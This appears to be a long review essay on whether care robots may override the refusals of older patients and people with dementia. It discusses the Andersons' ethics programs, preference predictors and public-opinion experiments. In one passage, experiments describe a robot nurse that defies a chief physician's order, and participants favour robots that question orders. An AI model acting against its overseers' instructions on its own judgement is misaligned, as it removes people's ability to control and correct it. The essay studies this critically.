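The committee's approach would still require judgement. If in the morning Mrs Pryce wants to stay at home, and in the evening she wants to go and find her dead husband, somebody has to work out what she wants overall. But that judgement would be about her will, so a decision-maker could no longer say that she wants one thing but would be better off with another. The Supreme Court's June ruling also gives weight to the views of people who lack legal capacity. However, it allows those views to count as consent to confinement, which can mean that these people lose a safeguard,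 whereas Article 12 is meant to give them more control.

*Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, published in December 2025, considers whether robots could support the autonomy of people with dementia. It draws on relational autonomy, the idea that people govern their lives with the help of others and partly through them. Friends and relatives can sustain the autonomy of someone with dementia by identifying her wishes, acting on them, and taking responsibility for justifying what they do. Kropf, the paper's author, thinks robots can do the first two to some extent. A robot could notice that a man needs the toilet and alert a nurse or go with him, and it would answer the same question repeatedly without impatience. Kropf doubts that robots can fully justify a decision, since what looks like a justification may only reflect their programming. He limits his claims to early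 dementia and admits that robots are still poor at reading gestures and expressions.

Much of the evidence Kropf cites concerns whether people enjoy robots, talk to them or stay mentally active. This evidence is relevant to autonomy, but it does not show that a robot can tell what someone wants when her words and behaviour conflict. His claim that robots act more objectively because they have no goals of their own is also doubtful, since a robot may serve its manufacturer's or buyer's goals.

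The idea of relational autonomy can make overruling someone look like supporting her. Kropf suggests that a robot can strengthen a person's autonomy by intervening when she might fall out of her chair. That may well be true if she wanted help. But if she was trying to get up and leave, the robot overruled her. Anyone who calls the intervention support should be able to say which of her wishes it serves.

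### Three positions on paternalistic robots

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, list six values for robots in the homes of older people: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that when these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use her walking frame, the robot should let her get up without it, and she should be able to switch off its prompts. Her age alone is no reason to treat her differently from middle-aged people, who take such risks without asking permission.

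The exceptions involve grave harm. A robot should refuse to drop its user over a balcony, because it cannot normally tell whether she is competent to make that request, and it may sometimes report a fall against her wishes. It cannot easily tell whether she is competent to refuse medicine either, but accepting that refusal only requires it to stop, whereas dropping her is irreversible. In both cases, doubt about her capacity is a reason for the robot to do less itself and, if the danger is serious, to fetch a human.

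Sorell and Draper are less convincing on rehabilitation. They suggest that a robot might be able to coerce someone into doing her exercises without violating her autonomy if she agreed to this when the robot arrived. But under the Mental Capacity Act, a patient who agreed to physiotherapy in March may refuse it in June if she still has capacity.

Liedo's study of the ROB-IN home robot, *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, is stricter about overriding the refusals of competent older people. One of its reasons comes from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that paternalism is permissible only within certain relationships. A parent may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger may not. Similarly, a relative might have some standing to keep salt away from a man with high blood pressure, but a robot cannot have the right kind of relationship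 with him, even if it knows more about salt. Liedo adds that a robot need not be left to handle such conflicts, because its user should still have family and health workers around him.

Paramedics are a problem for Ho's argument because they are strangers to most of the people they treat. The Mental Capacity Act does not require a relationship either. Liedo could reply that a paramedic has a recognised role and is accountable for how she performs it. That is a good reply, but it makes accountability more important than intimacy. Liedo also considers the robot unsuitable for anyone who loses capacity. This is hard to apply to Mrs Pryce, who loses capacity most evenings and regains it by breakfast, because removing the robot every afternoon would be impractical.

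In its 2020 opinion on robots, the German Ethics Council holds that only persons can be morally responsible and that robots should not choose their own goals, even if engineers make this possible. It says that when someone cannot give informed consent, relatives, nurses and doctors should work out together what that person would presumably want. The council also warns that people may feel treated like objects if a robot moves them without their consent.

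All three positions allow a robot to help people who have decided to intervene, but none supports letting it decide by itself to overrule a competent person for her own good. Sorell and Draper would, however, let it refuse a lethal request or report a serious fall.

### Mrs Pryce in the morning

When Mrs Pryce refuses her antibiotic on the second morning, she has capacity, because she can explain her reasons and knows the risk. Even if her decision is unwise, no doctor, daughter or robot may make her take the tablet. Forcing her would be hard paternalism in the German Ethics Council's sense.

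Her doctor can still offer a different antibiotic or something for the nausea, and explain which symptoms would be dangerous. He should also ask what she would want if the infection made her confused. In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance, and a spoken refusal can be binding. If the treatment is life-sustaining, she must make the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

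The robot should stop offering the tablet, bring her water, and tell the doctor what she said, as she has asked. It could also keep a recording of her reasons if she agrees.

### Mrs Pryce in the evening

The next dose is due at eight o'clock. Mrs Pryce asks where her husband is and pushes the glass away. She probably lacks capacity to decide about the antibiotic now, but that alone does not permit anyone to give it to her. She is likely to regain capacity by the next morning, and if her doctor says the dose can wait, it should. What she said that morning is strong evidence of her wishes, even if it was not a formal advance refusal. Crushing the tablet into her yoghurt would override those wishes by deception, when waiting is less restrictive.

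Suppose that by ten o'clock her temperature is 39.5 degrees, she is breathing fast and she no longer recognises her kitchen. This could be sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The robot should call an ambulance even if she tells it not to, because the call only brings someone who can assess her.

The paramedic has to talk to her, form a reasonable belief about her capacity, and work out what she would want. She refused tablets because they made her sick, and she expected to get better by drinking water. Nothing she said suggests that she would rather die than go to hospital. Her wish to stay in her own house is about avoiding a care home, and treatment may be her best chance of getting back there. Taking her to hospital is therefore probably in her best interests and consistent with her own will, as far as anyone can interpret it. Steadying her arm for a drip may be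 proportionate, but tying her to the bed all night because the ward is short of staff would not be.

Locking the door needs a separate decision. If she wants to go out and look for her husband, a neighbour who answers the bell might walk round the block with her. Locking the door for ten minutes until the neighbour arrives could be lawful restraint if she would otherwise wander into traffic. But if a council-funded lock keeps her in every evening for months while she pulls at the handle, her objections suggest that she is being deprived of her liberty, even in her own home. The council would have to apply to the Court of Protection, because the simpler authorisation scheme covers only hospitals and care homes.

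### Measurement, prediction and judgement

Deciding whether to override Mrs Pryce involves several kinds of work, and a machine is better suited to some than to others.

| Step | Kind of work | What a robot could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Taking her temperature and breathing rate | Measurement | Readings, if the sensors are reliable |
| Finding out what she said that morning | Measurement | A recording, if she agreed to it |
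| Checking whether she remembers what the doctor told her | Mostly measurement | Simple questions, repeated at different times |
| Deciding whether she can weigh the risk | Judgement | Examples of how she has reasoned |
| Estimating when she will regain capacity | Prediction | Her pattern over recent weeks |
| Estimating how likely serious harm is | Prediction | A risk estimate, with its error rate |
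| Deciding how bad the harm would be for her | Judgement | Reminders of what she values |
| Deciding whether a refusal or a pull at the handle is an objection | Judgement | A record of when it happens and how often |
| Finding a less restrictive option | Prediction and judgement | Suggestions, and what has worked before |
| Deciding whether restraint is proportionate and in her best interests | Judgement | Evidence for the person who decides |

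The categories overlap. Whoever set the robot to raise the alarm at 39 degrees judged how much risk is acceptable, although the alarm looks like pure measurement. A prediction also cannot determine what to do. If the robot estimates a 5 per cent chance that Mrs Pryce will need hospital, she may accept that risk at breakfast. At bedtime someone else has to decide whether it justifies waking the doctor, and another carer might reasonably decide differently given the same estimate.

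## Machines built to weigh a refusal or predict a wish

Since about 2005, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have tried to build machines that can do some of this judging. Their first program, Jeremy, took its name from Jeremy Bentham. As Misselhorn describes it, the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each possible action would be for each person affected, and how likely that was. Jeremy then calculated which action had the best balance of pleasure over suffering.

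The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism, largely because it can be unfair, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. He held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that each duty is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties. Machines have no intuition, so the Andersons looked for a rule to replace it.

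### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, presented a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma. A competent adult has turned down a treatment, and the worker can only accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program compares these two actions on three duties from medical ethics: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good). Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (strong fulfilment).

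Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. The patient understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are not too serious.

| | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go on persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Persuading minus accepting | −3 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

Adding up the scores favours persuading him only if a point of autonomy is worth exactly as much as a point of harm. The Andersons do not add up the scores, and *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) refers to their earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture how the duties relate to one another.

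Instead, their software learned a rule from examples. Scores in this range allow 18 possible cases of the dilemma. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, took the correct answers from a discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, assuming that other bioethicists would agree. They gave the program four cases, and the rule it found also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

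A fully autonomous decision, in their sense, is intentional and based on enough understanding. It is also sufficiently free from pressure by others and from internal constraints such as pain, drug effects or irrational fears. The religious refusal seems to meet these conditions, so the worker should accept it. In Misselhorn's summary of the rule, carers "override" the patient, but the Andersons wrote "challenge", which here means only trying again to persuade him.

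The 14 correct answers are less impressive than they sound, because all 18 cases are versions of one dilemma and somebody had already turned each of them into six numbers. Most of the difficulty in Mrs Pryce's case is in choosing those numbers. She refuses her antibiotic because the last course made her sick. A nurse who thinks this is a sensible reason would record the refusal as fully autonomous, and the program would advise her to accept it. A nurse who thinks it is an irrational fear would record a lower score and, since the infection could harm Mrs Pryce, would get the opposite advice.

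### A robot that reports refusals

Unlike MedEthEx, which leaves the action to a human, the Andersons' next system, EthEl, acts on its own conclusions. It reminds people to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to an "overseer", usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The scores then change as the hours pass.

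Suppose, for simplicity, that harm rises evenly to a maximum of 2 and that the robot calls the doctor when it reaches 1. If the full harm would take 24 hours to develop, the robot waits 12 hours after the missed dose, and if it would take six hours, the robot waits three. Misselhorn considers this better than a device that always calls the doctor after three refusals, because the robot contacts people neither too often nor too seldom.

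However, the overseer enters details about the medicine but not about why the patient refuses it. If the same number of hours had passed, EthEl would treat Mrs Pryce's reasoned refusal at breakfast the same way as her confused refusal at eight in the evening.

The Andersons put the procedure into a prototype using Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that can find a patient, bring her medicine and contact a nurse. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they say they believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They also imagine such a robot working in a care home. A resident who is deep in conversation says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because the delay matters little. By the second reminder, his doctor has warned that without the medicine he will soon be in a lot of pain. The robot explains this to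 him and, when he keeps ignoring it, tells a nurse.

A later version uses seven duties, including honouring commitments and staying ready for work. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows the robot comparing six actions when a reminder is due. It gives the reminder, the only action that honours its commitment, although charging its battery would leave it readier for work. Warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone else scores −2. The larger penalty seems right, because a patient can argue with a warning but may never learn that someone else was notified.

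### How GenEth learns

In these early systems the Andersons chose the duties and the range of scores themselves. Their later program, GenEth, starts with neither and works them out in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, demonstrate this with a robot that must either notify an overseer of a refusal or not:

1. In the opening case, the patient will come to harm unless he takes his medicine on time, and he refuses. The ethicist answers that the robot should notify. The program infers a duty to minimise harm.
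2. Next, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and he does not want it. The ethicist answers that the robot should not notify. Since the better action brings *less* benefit, the program suggests a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program asks what else makes silence better. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy.
3. Now the medicine would get rid of debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist answers that the robot should notify. To the program, this case looks identical to the previous one, so the two answers contradict each other. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by letting benefit range from −2 to +2.

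After each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It also swaps the two actions to create an example of a wrong answer. It starts with a rule that counts every action as better than every other. It then raises the minimum differences the rule requires until the rule fits all the ethicist's answers and none of the swapped ones. If one set of minimums cannot do this, the program adds another set as an alternative.

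Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the differences between notifying and not notifying on the duties concerning harm, benefit and autonomy. Under the resulting rule, notifying is better if:

- *h* is at least 1, or
- *b* is at least 3, or
- *h* is at least −1, *b* is at least −3 and *a* is at least −1.

For the medicine that brings a little comfort, *h* is 0, *b* is 2 and *a* is −2, which meets none of the three conditions. Swapping the actions makes *b* −2 and *a* 2, which meets the last condition, so the robot does not notify. For the medicine that relieves debilitating symptoms, *b* is 4 and the robot notifies.

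The Andersons then tested a case in which the patient would not answer at all. The scores were the same as for the man who declined a little comfort, but this time the ethicist wanted the robot to notify, so the program had to add a duty to maintain interaction. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, doubt that such additions could ever make a set of rules complete.

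### Whether the two rules conflict

GenEth's rule appears to contradict MedEthEx's. Suppose we apply GenEth's rule to the religious refusal, with persuading in place of notifying. The table gives *h* = 2, *b* = 2 and *a* = −3. The difference in harm alone is enough for the rule to favour persuading the patient, however autonomous his decision. If we swap the actions, accepting his refusal meets none of the conditions. But the MedEthEx rule protects his refusal because it is fully autonomous.

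The original papers explain most of this conflict. GenEth's rule covers whether to inform an overseer, not whether to keep pressing the patient. A robot could follow both rules by dropping the subject with the patient and telling his nurse that he had refused. The scales also differ, since autonomy in GenEth's reminder dilemma runs only from −1 to +1 and the patient's +2 falls outside that range. Anderson and Anderson explain in a footnote that this dilemma does not need the wider range, and they report that the new rule gives the same answers here as the old one.

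Some of the conflict is real, though. Anderson and Anderson treat notifying the overseer as the counterpart of trying again. If the religious refusal is scored on the narrower scale, the robot still notifies the overseer, because under the rule any expected harm outweighs any degree of autonomy. The two rules can agree only because the newer scale has the same score for a fully autonomous refusal and a doubtful one.

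Whether this matters depends on who receives the report. A nurse who learns of the religious refusal can talk to the patient and take no further action. Mrs Pryce asked her robot to tell her doctor but not her daughter. The rule cannot account for this request because it has only one "overseer".

### Whose judgement the machine learns

The Andersons answer such doubts by proposing to keep machines away from decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

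The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four areas and compared their answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. But about 60 per cent of the dilemmas came from the program's training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. The area that drew the most disagreement was whether to try again after a patient refuses treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. The Andersons comment that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in such a sensitive area.

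Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. They cite evidence that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different. They also think that a score misrepresents autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. To outweigh their gains, the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. The number of people who would profit from violating her autonomy seems irrelevant to how much it should count.

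Hooker and Kim would ask instead whether an action interferes with someone's "action plan", meaning what she intends to do and why. If a woman decides to cross the road once no cars are coming, pulling her back from an empty road interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the way of a car she has not noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one.

This idea fits Mrs Pryce's case well. She planned to do without tablets because she expected water to be enough, so calling an ambulance when she shows signs of sepsis does not interfere with her plan. But Hooker and Kim also hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy, although it may be wrong for other reasons. On that view, a confused woman pulling at a locked door may have no autonomy to violate just when she most needs somebody to take her objection seriously.

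Misselhorn asks what entitles ethicists to decide for other people. She draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that careful and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about ethics because evidence conflicts, moral concepts are vague, and life experience affects how people weigh things. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right carries special weight when a decision mainly affects them. She therefore considers it paternalistic for experts to choose a care robot's values without involving its users. The Andersons have since tried to give public opinion some influence, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

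She also thinks three duties leave out too much. Physical health and psychological well-being can conflict, and care also involves dignity, privacy, company and enjoyment. Numbers may not be able to represent all of these, and a gain in one may not make up for a loss in another.

Her remaining complaint is that the rule is rigid. Two residents who miss the same tablet get the same response, even if one worries constantly about her health and the other wants to be left alone.

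### A robot that learns its user's values

Misselhorn's alternative is a "moral avatar", a robot that represents its user's own moral character. Its designers would begin with the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which identifies what people need to be able to do and be to flourish. Interviews or focus groups with people who need care would make this list of values more specific. The robot would then present its user with scenarios, asking how insistently it should intervene if she has not moved for some time, or whether it should monitor her health constantly and report to a hospital.

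The robot would use its user's answers to work out how she ranks the values, and it would keep revising this profile as she commented on its decisions. She could overrule it at any time. For example, a man who worried about his heart might get frequent checks, while his neighbour might keep her robot off the internet. Misselhorn suggests that such a robot could protect people's autonomy better than relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own values.

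One objection is that people would have more control over a robot they operated themselves. Misselhorn replies that such a robot could not remind someone to take medicine they were about to forget. Misselhorn also prefers using scenarios to having a robot infer people's values by watching them, because the watching might violate their privacy.

Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, and who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. This is a serious restriction in a field where many users have dementia, but the design requires it. The user has to understand the scenarios, notice when the robot misjudges her and correct it. If she couldn't do this, nobody would check her profile, and the robot might treat her silence as approval.

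Mrs Pryce's case shows how hard the limit is to apply. In the morning she could answer the scenarios sensibly, and she might tell the robot to fetch a neighbour if she ever tried to go out at night looking for her husband. That evening she orders it not to fetch anybody. If the robot must always obey her latest order, her morning instructions are useless when she needs them most, but if it may sometimes disobey, the avatar loses the safeguard that made it acceptable. Many people are near this limit. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than normal ageing would explain, affects nearly 22 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over.

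### Deciding as the person would have decided

When someone cannot make a decision herself, others can try to decide as she would have done, a standard ethicists call *substituted judgement*. It can lead to a different choice from the best-interests standard, for example if a man would have refused a blood transfusion that would do him good. Baylor College of Medicine (2026) treats best interests as the standard to use when there is not enough information for substituted judgement. Best interests is also the only standard available for a patient who has never been able to form beliefs, values or preferences. Evidence of what a person would have wanted also matters under the best-interests test in English law.

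A relative usually provides this evidence, and relatives are often wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

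Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical model, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want if they lost capacity, and record characteristics such as age and sex. For a patient who could no longer decide, the model would estimate what people like her most often want. Shalowitz and colleagues had already tried a much cruder method in 2007. They assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. This assumption predicted patients' answers about as well as their surrogates did.

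In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed adapting a language model to predict one patient's wishes. They would train it on material such as her emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions, so that it could draw on what she had said and done as well as on facts about people like her.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure like 68 per cent means little unless we know how many patients want the treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would accept an antibiotic and 20 would refuse it. A predictor that always predicts acceptance is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about everyone who would refuse. Suppose the patients' relatives recognise 15 of the 20 refusers and wrongly expect 17 of the 80 accepters to refuse. The relatives are right in 78 cases, which is slightly worse overall, but they are far more useful to the patients who would refuse. Tests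 of predictors should therefore report accuracy separately for patients who would accept and those who would refuse.

People also change their minds. If one patient in five gives a different answer when asked again six months later, even a perfect record of the original answers would match only 80 per cent of the later ones. These studies also compare predictions with what people say about imagined situations while they still have capacity, and nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious person would have said that day.

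A personalised predictor needs a still more demanding test. Writing convincingly in a patient's style would be little evidence that it can predict the patient's wishes. Researchers would have to compare its accuracy with that of relatives, the survey-based model and a program that always gives the most popular answer, using questions whose answers were not in its training material.

Tests of whether language models give good ethical advice do not settle this either. Mugu's *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* evaluated such models on cases about patient autonomy. But a model might agree with doctors about when to respect a refusal and still be unable to predict what Mrs Pryce would refuse.

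### A prediction is not a decision

Even if a model could predict with 99 per cent accuracy that a woman would agree to an operation, her surgeon would still have to ask her, provided she is awake and has capacity. This is because consent and refusal are decisions she makes, not facts for others to discover.

This objection is weaker when she cannot decide, since a relative who says "Mum would have hated this" is also making a prediction. Accuracy alone would favour replacing the relative with the better predictor, but many people also care who decides. In a study published in 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues asked two groups of American hospital patients, one seriously ill and the other aged 80 or over, what doctors should do if a patient lost capacity. The choice was between following the patient's stated preferences about resuscitation and leaving the decision to the family and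 physician. The family and physician were chosen by 78 per cent of the seriously ill group and 71 per cent of the older group.

A relative can also do more than predict. If Mrs Pryce's daughter expects that her mother would refuse a drip, she can ask whether her mother knew that drips need not make people sick, and she can explain her decision the next morning. A predictor can give her a reason to reconsider, particularly if she is confusing her mother's wishes with her own. It might be most useful when it shows that people in her mother's position are almost evenly divided, because then no one could claim that the choice was obvious.

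### Statistics about other people

Another objection to a survey-based predictor is that it treats a person as a typical member of a group. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has compared this with a puzzle about legal evidence. If one company runs 80 per cent of the buses in a town, it is probably responsible when an unidentified bus hits a pedestrian, but a court would hesitate to make it pay on that evidence alone. Similarly, what most women of 84 would accept seems a poor basis for concluding that Mrs Pryce would accept antibiotics.

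Its defenders can reply that doctors rely on group data when they quote survival rates, and relatives do when they say old people hate hospitals. Group data is better than nothing when an ambulance brings in a stranger alone, but it is a bad substitute for what someone has said. On the second morning Mrs Pryce gave her reasons for refusing the tablet, and those reasons should count for more than a survey of ten thousand other women.

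Using a person's own data makes a prediction less dependent on group data, but may also hide the dependence that remains. If someone wrote very little, or mostly polite letters, a model has little evidence of how she would feel about a feeding tube. A language model will probably still produce a fluent answer, using what other people tend to write to fill the gaps. Her family would then be reading a prediction drawn from group data but written in her voice, which is harder to question than a percentage. A model that can show which of her statements support its answer, or report that it found none, would be much safer.

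### Earlier and later wishes

Sometimes there is plenty of evidence about what a person wants, but it conflicts. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious disease if she developed dementia. Dworkin argued that doctors should respect it, because the competent Margo had the right to decide how her life as a whole should go. Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied that the Margo who now enjoys her days has her own interests, which her earlier self should not be able to sacrifice.

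Using a predictor does not avoid this dispute, because someone has to choose its training data. A model trained on thirty years of a woman's letters will mostly reflect who she was when she wrote them, whereas a care robot that has learned from her behaviour over the past month will reflect who she is now.

Mrs Pryce has always said that she will stay in her own house. In two years she might be living in a care home, singing with the other residents and no longer asking to leave. A predictor trained on her letters might then predict that she would want to go home, while one trained on her recent behaviour might predict that she would rather stay. Both could be accurate, because they describe her at different times. Before anyone relies on either, her daughter and the staff have to decide how much authority her earlier wishes should still have, and they can't decide that by measuring accuracy.

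## How people judge robots that override patients

The Andersons took their robot's rules from ethicists, and Misselhorn would take a robot's rules from each user. A manufacturer could instead ask the public what a robot should do when a patient refuses treatment. Researchers have begun to collect such opinions, mostly by asking people to judge a robot's behaviour in a short story.

### Residents of Finnish care homes

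*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine care homes in southern Finland. An anthropologist read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient, then asked how they would feel if the nurse were human.

Most residents reacted with aversion or fear. They thought mainly about the patient's loss of control, and many became so absorbed in it that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most daily tasks felt most threatened. A few who needed a lot of care were less troubled and supposed they would get used to anything. Such acceptance is poor evidence that a practice is harmless, since people may have stopped expecting better.

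Some residents thought force would be worse coming from the human nurse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others preferred her because a patient could ask for her reasons or appeal to her sympathy. A 73-year-old woman said that a nurse could go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant. Two-thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did, and many were adamant that the robot itself was not responsible.

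### Four experiments on forced medication

Laakasuo and colleagues then used much the same story in four experiments. It is set in 2035, and Lena is either an experienced nurse or an advanced nursing robot. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses a drug. The chief physician has told Lena that the patient must take it, but Lena knows, from experience or from a database, that the drug is not absolutely necessary. Lena either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and respects the refusal.

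Each participant read one version and rated Lena's conduct on ten statements, for example that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant more approval. When Lena respected the refusal, people generally rated the nurse and the robot about equally. When Lena used force, they rated the robot lower than the nurse every time.

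| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a library in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether Lena was good or bad at the job | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if bad |
| 267 visitors to a library in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.72 on average |

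The published figure for the last experiment is 1.44, but judging by the statistics printed beside it, this is the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor. The four samples total 1,883 people, although the abstract gives 2,150.

In the last experiment, whether Lena used force affected scores more than whether Lena was a robot. The use of force accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained, while the extra disapproval of a robot that used force accounted for 6 per cent.

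Doubts about robots' skill do not explain the gap, because people marked down even a robot whose colleagues praised its precision. But when the human nurse was described as making constant mistakes, people rated her 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor and using force than for respecting the patient's refusal. A further experiment, with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions, found a similar reversal for a human nurse whose colleagues disliked her. People did not make this exception for the robot in either experiment. Participants may have felt that a bad nurse should not set her own judgement above a doctor's. If so, they were rating both her right to disobey and the patient's right to refuse.

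In the experiment on outcomes, the patient either stayed the same or died the next day of a sudden illness. Nothing in the story linked the death to the medicine, but people thought less of Lena's decision if the patient died, an effect philosophers call moral luck. According to the University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, people also held the human nurse more responsible for the death than they held the robot.

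People did not judge the robot more harshly when an AI replaced the chief physician, so they were not simply objecting to the amount of automation. The robot got the most approval when it disobeyed an AI doctor.

### Other differences between the stories

The human and robot versions of Lena also differ in wording. In the printed versions, the human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that it is better to use force. Readers who judge the robot may be reacting partly to that verb. A fairer test would use the same verb for both.

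The robot also had to disobey an order whenever it respected the patient's refusal. Laakasuo and colleagues accept that their participants may have been approving of a robot that can question its orders rather than of a patient's freedom to refuse.

The drug was not essential either, so we can learn little from these experiments about the evening when Mrs Pryce may have sepsis. People who dislike a robot forcing a nonessential drug on someone might still want a robot to steady Mrs Pryce's arm for a paramedic.

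The experiments show that people disapproved of forced medication less when the human nurse did it than when the robot did. The university's account overstates this result by reporting that people accepted forced medication by the nurse.

### A robot that insists without using force

Patrícia Arriaga and her colleagues tested a milder conflict with 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese. In the story, Mrs M., a patient at home with a physical illness and no cognitive problems, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A human or robot nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The nurse then either agrees to respect her decision or refuses to accept it and tells her she will have to take the medicine. The story ends before anyone uses force.

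People again rated the nurse who respected the refusal higher for moral acceptance, by 5.16 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale. This time, the ratings did not detectably differ between robot and human nurses, but people held the human more responsible, by 4.44 to 3.30.

The gap may have disappeared because the robot did not touch anyone, or because it gave a reason, which many of the Finnish residents thought a robot could not do. Another possible explanation is that both nurses followed instructions from an AI system, so the human version also involved a machine. Since all of this changed at once, and the participants came from different countries, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. An experiment could separate the effects of force and explanation by having a robot use force in two versions and explain why beforehand in only one.

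The same participants rated the nurse who respected the refusal much warmer than the one who insisted (4.88 against 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 against 5.14). They also trusted the insistent nurse slightly more, but only if she had talked about the medicine's benefits. A manufacturer that asked customers which robot seemed more competent might therefore build the one that insists after a patient refuses.

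### Disliking the decider or the decision

People can object to a machine making a decision without thinking it decided wrongly. Laakasuo and colleagues give the example of a child. Few people would let a child make a grave moral choice, but if somebody forced her to make one and it went badly, they would probably judge her leniently.

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray mainly studied objections to who makes a decision. They ran nine studies with online participants, mostly or entirely from the United States and Canada. In their medical story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it was for the doctor or computer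 to make such decisions.

When Jason died, the doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations. When Jason recovered, the scores were 3.43 and 2.71, a difference of 0.62. So people objected to the computer even when it made the same choice as the doctor and the boy was cured. The objection was statistically associated with a belief that the computer could not think and plan as the doctor could. In the version where Jason died, it was also associated with a belief that the computer could not feel, but the researchers had told participants in that version that the computer lacked compassion. Giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make people noticeably more willing to let it decide.

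Limiting the machine to an advisory role worked better. Of 100 people given a choice, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. Making the machine more accurate also helped, but only when people compared it directly with the doctor. If both were right 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the machine. If the machine was right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 75 per cent, about 72 per cent chose the machine. When each participant rated only one decider, the higher success rate made no clear difference.

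More recent work suggests that people also care how a machine reasons. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, which found that people distrust utilitarian moral advisers. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* quotes the view that trust depends on whether people are comfortable with an AI's moral reasoning, as well as on its accuracy. A robot that overrides a refusal to protect the patient's health may look utilitarian.

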